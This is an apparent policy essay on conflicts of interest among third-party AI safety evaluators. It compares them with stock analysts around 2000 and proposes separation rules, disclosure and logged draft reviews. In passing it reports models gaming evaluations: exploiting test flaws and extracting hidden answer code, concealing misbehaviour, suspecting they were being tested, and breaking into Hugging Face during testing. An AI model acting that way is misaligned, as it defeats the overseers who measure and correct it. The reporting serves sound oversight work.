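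*Audit Cards* (2025) proposes a standard checklist that developers or evaluators could add to existing reports, including system cards. The checklist covers six kinds of information: who the auditors were, what they examined, their methods, the resources and access they had, how they protected the integrity of the process, and who reviewed the work. The last two matter most for the problems at METR and Epoch, because a reader cannot tell from a finished report who was able to change it.

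The Frontier Model Forum's report asks more of evaluators than of developers. It says that good evaluators are rigorous, expert, secure and open about their limitations, and that developers should give them appropriate access but "only the minimum information necessary". It mentions independence of judgement but does not require evaluators to disclose who paid them, and it leaves sustainable funding for future work. The report describes its members' practices and does not claim to set a standard, so these omissions break no commitment, but they show that in 2025 the developers focused more on whether evaluators were competent and could keep secrets than on whether they were independent.

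OpenAI's *A shared playbook for trustworthy third party evaluations* (May 2026) addresses a different weakness, which is that results depend heavily on the harness, the software that lets a model use tools, keep track of a long task and retry after mistakes. A model can fail a task with a poor harness even if it could complete the same task with a good one. OpenAI therefore asks evaluators of its models' capabilities to run at least one baseline test through Codex, its own coding agent. OpenAI also gives METR and Apollo reasoning traces where they need them to look for deception.

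Under the playbook, evaluators should state what claim a test supports, describe the tasks and the exact system they tested, report the budget and harness, and explain how they checked for misleading results. For instance, METR at first estimated that GPT-5.4 could complete tasks that take a person about 13 hours. After reviewers excluded successes in which the model had exploited flaws in the test, the estimate fell to about 6 hours. An evaluator's judgement about what counts as cheating can therefore halve an estimate, so readers need to know how the evaluator made it.

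This is good advice, and some of it goes against OpenAI's short-term interest, since stronger tests are more likely to find that a model is dangerous. But the advice on budgets also shows how developers could affect results without editing a draft. When UK AISI raised the budget for one set of hacking tests from 10 million to 100 million tokens, performance improved by as much as 59 percent and was still rising at the limit. An evaluator with too few tokens will therefore tend to underestimate a model's capabilities, even if everyone is honest. Many evaluators get their tokens free from the developer. OpenAI's list of what a report should contain includes the size of the budget, but not who supplied it.

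## Where an evaluation contract differs from investment banking

Around 2000, a bank's analyst rated a company's shares while the bank sold that company investment banking services worth far more than the research. Most AI evaluators have little besides evaluations to sell a developer, and some refuse its money altogether. Some differences between the two arrangements weaken the pressure on evaluators to favor developers, but more of them strengthen it, mainly because an evaluator needs the developer's permission to do much of its work.

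### Payment for the report itself

Banks gave research away because they made their money from deals, whereas an evaluator charges the developer for the evaluation itself. Brundage and colleagues loosely estimate that a limited audit lasting a few weeks to a few months could cost $300,000 to $600,000. A deeper audit that relied less on the company's own statements might cost $1 million or more.

These sums are tiny by banking standards, which weakens the conflict of interest. A direct fee is also easier to disclose, because an evaluator can state in a single line who paid for a report and how much. Analysts' bonuses depended on so many factors that even an honest bank would have struggled to say how much of a bonus came from one company.

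But a small fee can matter a lot to a small organisation. Salomon earned $63 million from AT&T's wireless offering, which was only about 0.4 percent of its revenue for a year. Apollo Research had about 15 to 20 staff in January 2026, by Brundage and colleagues' estimate, so a $500,000 contract would cover a noticeable part of its payroll. That month it announced that it was becoming a public benefit corporation, a company that can make profits but commits itself to a public purpose, so it may come to care more about revenue.

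Direct payment also rules out the settlement's main remedy, which was to separate analysts' pay from banking revenue. Salomon could still pay its analysts from the firm's other income, but an evaluator funded entirely by developers' fees has no other income with which to pay its staff.

### Access as payment

METR takes no fees from developers, but its former researcher Lawrence Chan still felt pressure from them. In Axios' *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up* (2026), he said that companies give access voluntarily, so "you have to stay on their good side."

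Access is valuable because evaluators can't get it anywhere else. For an evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol in June 2026, OpenAI gave METR the final model, a version without guardrails, raw reasoning traces and updated answers to a questionnaire (METR, 2026). Such material leads to findings that few others can publish, which presumably help attract donors and researchers. Barnes listed free use of models as one reason METR was "not immune from conflicting incentives". An evaluator that turns down a fee can carry on working, but it still needs access from the developer to test an unreleased model.

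Developers can also reduce access gradually. Some testers told Axios that they now get days with a model instead of weeks. Researchers often have to share one connection to the model with other testers. Chan blames these problems on the voluntary system. They may have innocent causes, such as a rushed launch or a shortage of computing power, but an evaluator that gets four days instead of three weeks can't easily tell whether its last report was the reason.

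Stock analysts faced a similar pressure, since managers could stop returning their calls. But an analyst whom Enron ignored could still read its public filings, and some sceptics used those very successfully. An evaluator depends more on access that the developer controls, so the evaluator's conflict of interest is stronger than the analyst's, whether or not the developer pays.

#### Adding access to the calculation

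The earlier formula for when shading a report pays needs one more term. For an evaluator, let *p* be the amount by which a kinder report raises the chance that the developer invites it back. *F* is the fee for the next engagement and *A* is the value of future access, including free use of models and the research, donations and recruits that access brings. As before, *q* is the chance of exposure and *L* is what exposure would cost. Shading then pays when

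*p* × (*F* + *A*) > *q* × *L*

Suppose that softening a report raises the chance of another invitation by 20 percentage points and that the next contract is worth $500,000. Suppose also that there is a 5 percent chance of exposure, which would cost the evaluator $20 million in lost donations, contracts and access. The expected loss from softening is then $1 million. Counting only the fee, the expected gain is 0.2 × $0.5 million, or $0.1 million, so the evaluator does much better by being honest. If future access is worth another $5 million, the expected gain rises to 0.2 × ($0.5 million + $5 million), or $1.1 million, which exceeds the expected loss.

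If the same evaluator refused the fee, the gain from shading would fall by less than a tenth, from $1.1 million to $1 million. The gain would then equal the expected loss.

More valuable access also gives the evaluator more to lose, because developers have little use for a discredited evaluator. But in this example, each extra dollar of access adds 20 cents to the gain from shading and at most 5 cents to the expected loss. Access gives the evaluator a net incentive to shade whenever *p* is larger than *q*.

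Nobody has measured *A*, and *L* varies a lot between organisations. If exposure would cost METR as much as the $71 million it raised in six months, a 5 percent chance of exposure would mean an expected loss of about $3.6 million, and shading would be a bad choice even if METR cared only about its own interests. A small, little-known evaluator has less reputation to lose and may need the next invitation more.

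### A handful of developers

METR's *Our current approach to assessing risks of loss of control* shows how few companies an evaluator may depend on. All 12 of the model evaluations that METR lists as partnerships were of models from OpenAI or Anthropic. Nine of the reports covered OpenAI's models and five covered Anthropic's, including two that covered both. If OpenAI had refused to take part, METR would have lost seven reports and half of two others. METR has also run pilot risk assessments with Google DeepMind, Meta and Amazon, which brings the total to only five companies.

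Rules for other professions often treat a client as a threat to independence once the client pays 10 or 15 percent of a firm's fees. An evaluator would need at least seven equally large clients to keep each below 15 percent, and more than ten to keep each below 10 percent. There are hardly that many frontier developers outside China, and they would all have to hire the same evaluator. Brundage and colleagues suspect that AI may need a higher limit, but an evaluator could also find customers outside frontier AI.

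Developers depend on evaluators too. Few organisations can credibly test whether a company might lose control of its AI agents, which gives the best-known evaluators some bargaining power. But a developer can usually launch its model without an outside report, while an evaluator needs the developer's cooperation to report on an unreleased model. On balance, the conflict of interest is stronger because evaluators have so few customers.

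### Findings that events never test

Anyone could look up how a share performed after an analyst recommended it, so Michaely and Womack could show without inside information that underwriters' recommendations had done worse than those of other firms.

Safety findings are often much harder to score. Suppose an evaluator puts the chance that a model will cause a catastrophe within a year at 1 percent, when it is really 5 percent. The year will probably pass without a catastrophe either way, with a probability of 99 percent under the evaluator's estimate and 95 percent under the true one. Even ten such years in a row, with the same risk each year, would be only about 1.5 times as likely under the lower estimate. Warnings are also hard to judge, because if a developer responds by adding safeguards and nothing bad happens, the safeguards may have worked or the warning may have been wrong.

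Some findings do get tested once a model is public, when users may soon discover that it can do something an evaluator thought it couldn't. Failures during testing can also become visible. Axios reported that in July 2026 OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, during safety testing. The break-in would have proved wrong anyone who had vouched for the security of those tests.

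Even a measurement can leave a lot of room for judgement. The treatment of cheating had halved METR's estimate for GPT-5.4, and it mattered far more for GPT-5.6 Sol, which in one task extracted hidden source code that gave the expected answer. Using its standard method, which counts cheating as failure, METR estimated that the model had a 50% chance of completing tasks that take a person about 11 hours. The estimate rose to about 71 hours when METR excluded the cheating attempts, and to more than 270 hours when it counted them as successes.

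METR published all three figures and said none was a robust measurement. An evaluator that wanted to please OpenAI could have published only the lowest and truthfully said it had followed its usual method. When several answers are defensible, *q* is small, which makes the conflict stronger.

### No second report with the same access

At least 15 sell-side analysts covered Enron, and an investor who distrusted all of them could subscribe to a newsletter. Someone who doubts an evaluator's report on an unreleased model can rarely find another report based on the same access to the model.

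People can test a public model without an invitation, but they take some risk. Stanford HAI's *Safeguarding Third-Party AI Research* (2025) examined the policies of seven large developers and found that none fully protected outside researchers. Terms of service prohibited much safety research, and companies sometimes suspended researchers who reported flaws.

Outsiders may not know that the first evaluation took place, since METR keeps some of its work with developers secret. The lack of a second report makes the conflict of interest worse, but more reports help little if the evaluators share a motive. All 15 analysts once rated Enron a buy. Rival banks wanted Enron's business, just as rival evaluators would want to evaluate the same developer's next model.

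OpenAI and Anthropic have evaluated each other's models, which gives readers a report from a company whose interests differ from the developer's. A competitor has little reason to flatter the developer, although it may soften its criticism if the developer is about to report on its models in turn.

### Bad news in private

A company that pressed an analyst for a better rating wanted to influence investors, and it learned nothing about itself from the result. An AI developer, by contrast, may not know what its own model can do, and an outside test can reveal a problem in time for the developer to fix it.

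In July 2025, OpenAI worked with CAISI to look for security flaws in ChatGPT Agent, which carries out online tasks for users. Brundage and colleagues say that CAISI and UK AISI have both found safety issues that developers fixed before release. An evaluator that reports only good news is useless to the developer's engineers, so the conflict of interest is considerably weaker than in investment banking.

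The developer has less reason to want the same news published. Brundage and colleagues point out that public reports of safety incidents can cause a media backlash, which may tempt developers to obscure information and evaluators to soften their conclusions. In the formula, *p* may be negative for the private report and positive for the public one. Hiding flaws from the engineers would make an evaluator less likely to be invited back, and embarrassing the company in public might do the same. The evaluator's safest course would be to tell the developer everything and the public less, which it could do without writing anything false.

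Any softening is therefore most likely to be in the public version's omissions and tone. Someone who has seen both versions is best placed to notice it. METR made a similar check in 2025, when it compared Anthropic's full report on sabotage risk with the public one. It found the redactions justified on balance and also criticised some of Anthropic's reasoning.

Even private bad news can be unwelcome. A finding that arrives a few days before launch might force the developer, under its own safety rules, to delay the release, so its managers may prefer not to know.

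### Missions, donors and careers

Banks' analysts nearly always erred towards optimism, but evaluators could err in either direction. METR says humanity could lose control of advanced AI, and that its mission is to publish evidence so that the world can avoid catastrophic mistakes. People who join an organisation for that reason may find an alarming result easier to believe than a reassuring one. Alarming results may also help the organisation raise money.

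The same mission can also be a reason to go easy on a developer. Someone who fears that the next model will be the dangerous one has a strong reason to protect the access needed to examine it, and might sincerely decide that keeping this access justifies softening a few sentences. A mission can therefore increase *A*, even for people who don't care about money.

Some donors have ties to developers. SaferAI, a nonprofit that scores companies' safety practices, gets most of its money from Jaan Tallinn, according to *Who Funds the Watchdogs*, a 2026 newsletter article. Tallinn led a $124 million investment in Anthropic in 2021 and is an observer on its board. An Anthropic researcher also advises SaferAI on technical projects, including its ratings method.

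SaferAI consistently ranks Anthropic first, which could reflect these ties or Anthropic's practices. But it has lowered Anthropic's score three times, from 2.2 out of 5 to the equivalent of 1.7, so the ties have not made it uncritical. Tallinn is a much smaller supporter of METR. Longterm Wiki's *Grant to Model Evaluation & Threat Research (METR)* records a 2025 grant of up to $548,000 from him, less than 1 percent of what METR raised in six months of 2026.

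Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy, matters more because of its size. It supplies roughly 30 to 40 percent of the AI safety funding traced in the newsletter article, and it gave Epoch AI $22.7 million in October 2026. Its co-founder Holden Karnofsky joined Anthropic's technical staff in January 2025 and is married to Anthropic's president, Daniela Amodei. The article found no evidence that he had influenced Coefficient Giving's grants while at Anthropic.

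Relying on a few donors can be as precarious as relying on a few clients. Redwood Research, a nonprofit that studies how to control unsafe AI, reported $10 million in revenue for 2023 and $22,060 for 2024, possibly because a large grant had ended.

Evaluators and developers also hire from the same small group of people. Barnes wrote that METR competes with developers for staff. Many experts also own shares in the companies they might evaluate, and excluding everyone who does could leave too few qualified evaluators. An evaluator who hopes to work at OpenAI next year has a personal reason to judge it leniently, and one who left OpenAI in protest may be biased against it.

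Overall, these ties probably make flattery less common than it was among analysts, but they make reports harder to interpret. Because analysts' bias ran in one direction, investors could learn to read a "hold" as a "sell". Readers can't adjust for an evaluator's bias in this way unless they know its direction.

### Closer comparisons than stock analysts

Financial auditors and credit raters may seem better comparisons, because the parties they judge pay them directly. Penetration testers, whom companies hire to break into their own computer systems, use methods that look even more like an evaluator's.

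| Reviewer | Who pays | Reward for being lenient | How mistakes come to light |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stock analyst around 2000 | The analyst's bank, partly from issuers' fees | Banking deals and contact with managers | Share prices |
| Financial auditor | The company it audits | Repeat audits and other work | Corrected accounts, bankruptcies, inspections |
| Credit rater | The borrower | More bonds to rate | Defaults |
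| Penetration tester | The owner of the system | Repeat work | Real break-ins |
| AI evaluator | A developer, donors or a government | Future access, sometimes fees | Incidents, if at all |

Auditors are the closest match for a paid evaluator. They examine confidential records, check what a company says about itself and report to outsiders. They can also come to depend on a large client, as Andersen did with Enron. Brundage and colleagues describe an "expectations gap", in which the public thinks an audit rules out fraud while the auditor promises only reasonable assurance. Readers could easily make the same mistake about a report that a model passed its tests.

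A public company must have an audit, so if it fires its auditor it must hire another. Most developers can drop an evaluator without replacing it, so the comparison with auditors makes evaluators look more secure than they are.

Like an evaluator judging the risk of a catastrophe, a credit rater estimates the chance of an unlikely event, sometimes from confidential information. But credit raters had strong bargaining power, which evaluators lack, because borrowers had almost no alternatives. Defaults across thousands of bonds also show whether a rater's grades are reliable, and there is no comparable record for AI catastrophes.

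Penetration testing is the best analogy for the developer's own interest in hearing bad news. Brundage and colleagues note that testers can attack a company's systems while staying on good terms with it, often over several rounds of repairs. The results also have the same limits as those of many AI evaluations. A successful attack proves that a weakness exists, but a failed one is little evidence of security, because a better-funded attacker might succeed. The comparison leaves out the public, however. A penetration tester writes mainly for the client, who suffers directly if the system is weak, whereas much of the harm from an unsafe model could fall on people who have no contract with anyone involved.

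Stock analysts remain the best comparison for an unpaid evaluator such as METR. In both cases the report is free, and any reward for leniency would come later, through the goodwill of the company it covers. The 2003 settlement tried to address that kind of influence as well as direct payments.

### Evidence that evaluators have softened findings

The clearest public evidence of softening is METR's admission that it sometimes left weak but unflattering claims out of the report on its 2026 pilot, though this softening was mild.

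The two METR reports that OpenAI's communications and legal team had to approve show less sign of it. Lucas Sato of METR listed what was removed from the first, on GPT-5: details of a checklist of assurances, some longer extracts from reasoning traces, and some context about an interim report that METR had sent OpenAI. He said none of these cuts affected METR's conclusions or tone.

METR says the same about OpenAI's review of the GPT-5.6 Sol report. METR had an informal understanding that OpenAI would check only for confidential information. But it warns that OpenAI had the legal right to block any conclusion about risk that depended on non-public information, and that readers should not treat the evaluation as "robust formal oversight".

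These assurances come from the organisation whose independence is in question, and outsiders can't compare the drafts. The assurances are still fairly credible, because METR volunteered the awkward details and published findings that were probably unwelcome to OpenAI. It wrote that GPT-5.6 Sol's detected cheating rate was higher than that of any public model it had tested with the same software, and that the model had concealed misbehaviour.

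Apparently nobody has published evidence like the Merrill e-mails about an AI evaluator. This is only mildly reassuring, because investigators obtained those e-mails by subpoena, after a market crash gave them a reason to look. Michaely and Womack's statistical approach can't be used either, because there are too few reports and no comparison group of evaluators who have the same access but nothing to lose by criticizing the developer.

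## Separation rules rewritten for an evaluation organisation

Nobody can yet measure how often evaluators soften their reports, so rules have to address the pressures to do so without waiting for proof of harm. Addendum A is a reasonable place to start, because most of its clauses still make sense if the banker is replaced by the person at the evaluator who negotiates contracts and access and wants the developer to come back. The clauses offer less protection than they did at a bank, because an evaluator that loses its main developer may have to lay people off.

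### Keeping negotiators away from the findings

The basic rule is that staff who sell evaluations or negotiate access may not supervise evaluators, judge their performance or discuss findings with them before publication. This removes everyday pressure, such as a colleague mentioning halfway through a test that renewal talks start next week.

Evaluators need to talk to negotiators more than analysts needed to talk to bankers, because only the evaluators know what access a test requires. Chaperones would work for these conversations. An evaluator could ask for a version of the model without safeguards through the head of research, or with a compliance officer on the call, and discuss only what the test needs and what the developer has offered. Evaluators should be free to write directly to the developer's engineers about technical faults, in a channel the compliance officer can read later,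 because nobody can wait for a chaperone if the connection to a model fails at midnight, four days before launch.

Some evaluators already have something like information walls. At METR, only the researchers on an evaluation can generate or see an unreleased model's answers, and they work in a secret copy of METR's code. These controls protect developers' secrets from the public and possibly from other developers, since Brundage and colleagues mention a worry that information could leak between companies that share an auditor. The banks' walls before 2003 had a similar purpose and did little to stop influence on analysts. Still, an evaluator with such controls could easily extend them to keep negotiators away from drafts.

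The rule is weakest for an organisation's leaders. In an organisation of 20 people, the director probably negotiates the big contracts and also approves the reports. METR admitted that its relationships with companies affected its 2026 pilot. Separating sales from research would have done little about this, because METR was selling nothing and the whole organisation needed the companies' cooperation. A narrower rule might have helped, such as having someone who doesn't manage the relationship with a company decide which of its removals to contest.

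Several smaller clauses carry over with little change.

| Rule for the evaluator | Pressure it removes | Cost | Where it fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| The board sets each team's budget without regard to fees from the developer it tests | Starving a team whose report lost a client | Money follows demand more slowly | The total still shrinks when a developer leaves |
| A colleague outside the team reviews every change to a conclusion after the first draft | Quiet softening by the team or its manager | A few days per report | The colleague has the same employer |
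| Staff report any attempt to influence a finding, whatever the motive | Pressure from directors, donors and developers | Some false alarms | People rarely report a hint |

The words "whatever the motive" fill a gap in Addendum A, which covered only attempts to influence research for the sake of banking business.

### Pay and promotion

Addendum A let firms tie an analyst's pay to firm-wide revenue, which was nearly harmless at a bank as large as Salomon. At an evaluator, the same allowance could defeat the purpose of the separation rules. If one developer supplies 65 percent of revenue, an employee with a $50,000 bonus proportional to total revenue loses $32,500 when that developer leaves.

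An evaluator's rule therefore has to be stricter than the bank's. No bonus, raise or promotion should depend on total revenue, renewals or access won. Fixed salaries are the simplest way to comply. METR advertises base salaries competitive with those of top AI labs on its *Careers* page, so at least one donor-funded evaluator thinks it can recruit that way. But fixed salaries don't fall when income does, so an evaluator would need savings, perhaps a year of its largest client's fees, to keep its team while it looked for other work. A young organisation could take years to save that much.

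The settlement also tied part of analysts' pay to accuracy. This rule is harder to copy because few safety findings are ever clearly proved right or wrong. An evaluator could base promotions partly on whether a second team can reproduce a person's results and whether users later find model abilities that person missed. It shouldn't pay people for the number of dangers they find, because that would replace one bias with another. Under any pay rule, everyone at a small evaluator would still know which client funds their salaries.

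### Side services and shares

Some of what evaluators do for developers already looks like consulting. The Frontier Model Forum describes supplementation, in which outside experts design tailored tests for a developer's internal use. It also describes confirmation, in which outsiders check whether a developer's own tests were sound. An organisation that did both for the same developer could be confirming a test it had designed.

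A strict rule would forbid an evaluator from selling anything except evaluations to a developer it is evaluating or has evaluated in the past year. The evaluator could still report a flaw and suggest a remedy, but it could not take money to build the remedy. The rule would remove both the extra revenue and the evaluator's temptation to approve its own work. Developers would lose access to some expertise, since few people understand both AI and, say, virology, and the best person to design a safeguard may work for the organisation that tests it.

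A hypothetical evaluator has $20 million in yearly revenue. Developer A pays it $4 million for evaluations and $9 million for side services, and other developers pay it $7 million for evaluations. Developer A's $13 million is 65 percent of the evaluator's revenue.

| Arrangement | Paid by A | Total revenue | A's share |
|---|---|---|---|
| No limit on side services | $13 million | $20 million | 65% |
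| Side services to A capped at $1 million | $5 million | $12 million | 42% |
| Side services banned | $4 million | $11 million | 36% |
| The same $9 million of services sold to customers it does not evaluate | $4 million | $20 million | 20% |

The ban costs the evaluator 45 percent of its revenue, and A still provides more than a third of what remains. To bring A's share down to 15 percent, the upper limit common in other professions, the other developers would have to pay about $22.7 million, more than three times what they pay now. The table excludes the evaluator's free use of A's models. If that use were worth $1 million a year, counting it would raise A's share under the ban to 42 percent.

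The ban may nonetheless be enough to change what the evaluator does. Suppose, as before, that a softer report raises the chance of keeping the client by 20 percentage points and carries an expected penalty of $1 million. With $13 million at stake, softening is worth 0.2 × $13 million, or $2.6 million. The ban reduces the stake to $4 million, so softening is worth only $0.8 million, which is less than the penalty. But if future access to A's models is worth another $5 million, the stake rises to $9 million and softening is worth $1.8 million, which exceeds the penalty again. The ban is enough on its own only if access is worth less than $1 million.

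A cap is easier to accept but much less useful. The evaluator still judges its own work, and in this example it loses most of the revenue anyway. Selling the services to other customers is the better option if there are buyers, such as banks or hospitals that want advice on the AI they use.

An evaluator might try to keep its consulting revenue by moving the work to a sister company. The Alabama Securities Commission text has a comparable exemption for the bank's investment-advice affiliates, but only if they shared no staff who could influence the bank's research and an outsider assessed their independence from the bank every year. Those conditions might deal with influence between colleagues, but if the same people own both companies, the owners still get 65 percent of the combined revenue from A. Any limit on dependence should therefore count the two companies together.

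Shares create a similar conflict for individuals. Brundage and colleagues recommend that lead auditors hold no direct stake in the company they audit, and that everyone else on the audit disclose any stake they have. It would be safer to bar leads from holding direct stakes in any frontier developer, because someone with shares in a rival gains from a harsh report. Index funds matter less, since a person with $200,000 in a fund that has 2 percent of its money in a developer has only $4,000 invested in that company.

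The rule mostly burdens former employees of developers that are still private, who may be unable to sell their shares at short notice. It also does not cover some interests, such as a spouse's shares or the hope of a job that comes with shares.

### Taking on and dropping a developer

The 2003 settlement required a bank that stopped covering a company to publish a final report explaining why. Under an equivalent rule for evaluators, someone outside the negotiations would record, before work began, why the organisation was taking the job, covering how risky the model is, what access the developer has offered and what the organisation could learn from the test. The fee would not be an acceptable reason. If the evaluator later dropped the developer, it would also record why, and a board member could compare the two records.

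When an engagement ended, the evaluator would publish a short notice giving the dates, which side ended it, whether the developer had already seen any findings, and whether the two sides had disagreed over access or a draft. This would stop a developer from leaving quietly after unfavourable findings, as developers could in METR's pilot.

METR gave companies that option because some might not have joined an untested exercise without it, and a report on three companies is better than none. A notice could also reveal that a developer has an unreleased model. Delaying the notice until the model launches, or for six months if there is no launch, would mostly solve that problem. Publishing only a yearly count of unfinished engagements would not hide much, because readers could guess which clients were involved when an evaluator has only five.

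A developer can also get around the rule by not sending the evaluator its next model, since the partnership never formally ends and there is nothing to announce. An evaluator could partly fix this by publishing a list of every developer it has worked with and the date of each one's last engagement. METR's public list of model reports comes close, since readers can work out from the dates when a partnership became inactive.

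### What goes on the first page

The settlement's warning to investors was the same on every report. An evaluator can do better at almost no cost, because it knows what each developer paid and supplied. For the evaluator in the example, after the ban, the first page might read:

> Developer A paid us $4 million for evaluations this year, 36 percent of our revenue, and gave us free model use worth about $1 million. We had the final model for nine days. We asked for a version without safeguards and did not get one. The developer requested seven changes to this report, and we made four.

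This shows readers how much the evaluator stands to lose and how thoroughly it could investigate. The Canadian government has asked for something similar in spirit. According to Innovation, Science and Economic Development Canada's *What information should AI evaluators share?*, evaluators should be as transparent as possible by default, and readers should be able to assess an evaluation's quality and limits. METR promises to disclose in its assessments any conflict of interest it hasn't been able to remove. Its report on GPT-5.6 Sol rightly put the note about OpenAI's approval above the summary.

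An evaluator should account for limits on its access in its conclusion as well as disclose them. Financial auditors have standards for what to do when a client withholds evidence, and Brundage and colleagues want AI auditors to follow these standards by drawing an adverse inference when a company refuses access without a good reason. In the example, the evaluator would write that it could not rule out a dangerous ability in the model because it had tested only the version with safeguards, rather than write that it had found none.

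Developers may object that disclosing a fee reveals their bargaining position. Disclosing a range instead, such as $1 million to $5 million, would address that objection without hiding much. Free model use is harder to value, since the list price exceeds the developer's cost but is close to what the evaluator would otherwise have paid. The evaluator also has to secure the right to disclose any of this, because contracts like OpenAI's treat their own terms as confidential.

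Disclosure removes very little pressure on the evaluator. It mainly helps readers decide how far to trust the result, and even an attentive reader can't tell from "36 percent of our revenue" how much to adjust it.

### A record that events can check

The settlement required each bank's quarterly list of ratings to include the period in which a price target was expected to be met and an explanation of what each rating meant. These details would matter even more for evaluators, whose findings are often too vague to score. For example, in its 2026 pilot report, METR expected rogue deployments to become substantially harder to shut down "in the coming months". The warning is useful, but a reader would struggle to judge a year later whether it was right.

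A public record would list each main finding with the model version, the date, the test budget and what would show the finding to be wrong. Catastrophes are too rare for predictions about them to be scored, so the evaluator would also predict smaller events. It might give a 90 percent chance that nobody will publish a general method for bypassing the model's safeguards within three months of launch. If an evaluator made ten predictions at 90 percent and only six came true, the chance of doing that badly by bad luck alone would be about 1 in 80, assuming the predictions were independent.

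The record has to stay comparable when methods change. METR handled this sensibly when it expanded its set of software tasks. According to OpenAI, METR reported the change and retested models under the new setup. Findings also go out of date. Brundage and colleagues suggest that each finding state the conditions it depends on, such as the model version and its safety settings, and lapse when those conditions change.

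The record would make it more likely that someone notices a pattern of leniency by the evaluator. It would also take time, and it would give cautious people a reason to predict only what is nearly certain, so readers should be suspicious of a perfect score. The record would be weak evidence of how well an evaluator judges the largest risks, since someone who is good at predicting bypassed safeguards may still be poor at judging the chance of a disaster.

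### Reviewing a draft before publication

Developers have good reasons to see a report before the public does. A draft may describe an attack that still works or reveal how the company trained a model. It may also contain errors, since outsiders often misunderstand a system they have used for only two weeks. METR calls it "very reasonable" for developers to check drafts for accidental disclosure of sensitive intellectual property.

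Existing contracts give developers too much control over what evaluators publish. OpenAI, for example, had the right to block some of METR's conclusions about GPT-5.6 Sol, and METR could count on publishing only the parts that rested on public information. Evaluators get special access so they can learn things that aren't public, so their most valuable conclusions are the ones a developer is most able to block.

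The settlement's rules for the Independent Monitor's draft are a better model. The bank could comment on the whole draft, but could request confidential treatment only for its proprietary commercial and financial information. An evaluator could adopt similar rules for a chaperoned review.

The contract would first list the types of information that count as sensitive, such as training details, product plans, working attack methods and hazardous scientific information. It would also state that the evaluator's overall conclusion never counts as sensitive. Agreeing on these terms before the test matters because nobody knows at that point which details will be embarrassing.

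After finishing its draft, the team would leave a dated copy with the evaluator's outside lawyer. The developer would then get the draft and a week to respond, about as much notice as METR gave companies in its pilot. Only the developer's security, legal and technical staff would take part, and they would send every request in writing to the evaluator's compliance officer. If a technical point needed a conversation, the compliance officer would join the call. The developer's communications staff could prepare a public reply but could not ask for edits.

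The developer could make two kinds of request. It could point out a factual error and supply evidence, or identify a sensitive detail and say which category it belongs to. Some invented examples show how the evaluator would handle these requests.

| Request from the developer | What the evaluator does | What the public log says |
|---|---|---|
| "You tested the 3 May version, not the final one" | Checks its records and corrects the date | Factual correction: model version |
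| "These steps still get past our safeguards" | Removes the steps and keeps the finding | Attack details withheld until repaired, or for 90 days |
| "Leave out the size of the training run" | Removes the figure and states whether the conclusion depends on it | Training detail removed |
| "Say 'limited' instead of 'inadequate'" | Refuses | Request to soften wording refused |
| "Drop the comparison with our competitor" | Refuses, unless the comparison is inaccurate | Request to remove a comparison refused |

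The evaluator would have the final say on facts and would publish if the developer missed the deadline. On sensitive details, the developer's decision should stand at first, because the evaluator can restore a removed paragraph later but can't retract a published attack method. If the evaluator thought a removal was unjustified, it could publish the rest on time, mark the gap and ask an arbitrator who is allowed to see the material to decide. Brundage and colleagues also propose arbitration for redaction disputes, and want audit reports to include the company's objections where appropriate.

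#### The log

The log would appear with the report and cover every request, including those the evaluator refused. The contract would have to give the evaluator an explicit right to publish the log. Ideally, the developer would also promise not to sue over a report that had gone through the review in good faith, since developers have far more money for lawyers than evaluators do.

Some of this is already done. METR (2026) published both the original and the updated version of its critical review of Anthropic's argument about automated research, with an appendix on the differences. METR did the same for its review of Anthropic's report on sabotage. For GPT-5, however, the list of what METR had removed appeared in a comment by Sato on the internet forum LessWrong. The list was helpful, but few readers of the evaluation would have thought to look there.

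METR's pilot report came with a one-sentence statement that, apart from removals noted in the text, no removed information was important to its conclusions. The statement is useful, but companies had some interesting supporting details removed without any change to it. A full log of removals would at least show how many there were.

A stricter rule is needed when removing material would leave readers too confident. The evaluator should then weaken its conclusion or say plainly that evidence on the other side is missing. For example, OpenAI describes a test in which Apollo led GPT-5.5 to understand that high scores might block its release. The model still answered correctly, which is reassuring. But its reasoning traces showed moderate or stronger signs that it suspected its alignment was being tested in 52 percent of the samples, and in none of the comparison samples. OpenAI reported both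 results. If a developer had removed the second as confidential, every remaining sentence would have been true, but readers would have trusted the first result too much.

#### What the review can't catch

The log has drawbacks. A competitor might learn something from a label as specific as "training detail removed", so the categories have to stay broad. Some developers might share less if they knew their requests would become public. METR has said it supports trying out evaluations without the added friction of a formal oversight relationship, and a procedure this elaborate would add friction.

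The larger weakness is that an evaluator can soften the report before anyone reviews it. A log of requests would not have recorded the claims that METR left out of its pilot report on its own initiative. The lawyer's copy doesn't help either if the draft was already mild. A colleague outside the team could compare the draft with a list of findings that the team kept during the test, and ask about anything missing. This check would catch omitted results more easily than softened wording.

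The developer still decides whether to send the evaluator its next model, so an evaluator with a contractual right to publish a log entry such as "request to soften wording refused" may prefer not to use it. The contract should make publishing the log a duty, so that the developer can't blame the evaluator for choosing to publish.

### Cooling-off periods

The settlement barred the Independent Monitor and the Independent Consultant from working for the bank for three years afterwards. Evaluators' staff need a similar rule for moves both to and from developers, since a person may go easy on a future employer or hold loyalties or grudges towards a former one.

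A three-year waiting period is too long in this field. METR's list of model reports begins in March 2023. Someone who left OpenAI that month and waited three years could have worked on only the last two of the 15 reports. One year is more realistic. Staff would not lead an evaluation of a developer within a year of leaving it, or take a job with a developer within a year of leading an evaluation of it. Anyone who started discussing a job with a developer would have to disclose it and leave any evaluation of that developer.

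A waiting period before staff can join a developer makes recruitment harder, because some good researchers will not accept a job that delays their next one. The evaluator may also be unable to enforce it, since California, where several leading developers have their headquarters, voids most agreements that restrict where people may work next. The duty to report job talks is easier to enforce and deals with the most urgent case, a person who is negotiating a salary with the company whose model they are evaluating. No waiting period can do much about someone who hopes to join OpenAI in three years and wants to keep its goodwill.

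### Can a small organisation afford this?

An organisation of 15 people is too small for separate departments, but most of these rules require only separate roles, some of which one person can fill part-time. Even the settlement let the lawyers dedicated to research belong to the bank's wider legal department. If a part-time compliance officer cost $150,000 a year, the evaluator in the example would spend 1.4 percent of its remaining $11 million on one. An evaluator with $1.5 million would spend 10 percent, so it would do better to share the officer with a few other evaluators.

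Some of the controls needed for separation already exist because developers demanded them. Apollo Research limits access to files by role, gives sensitive information to as few people as is practical, and treats every new project as highly confidential by default. An organisation that can protect developers' secrets this way can also apply the same controls to its own drafts.

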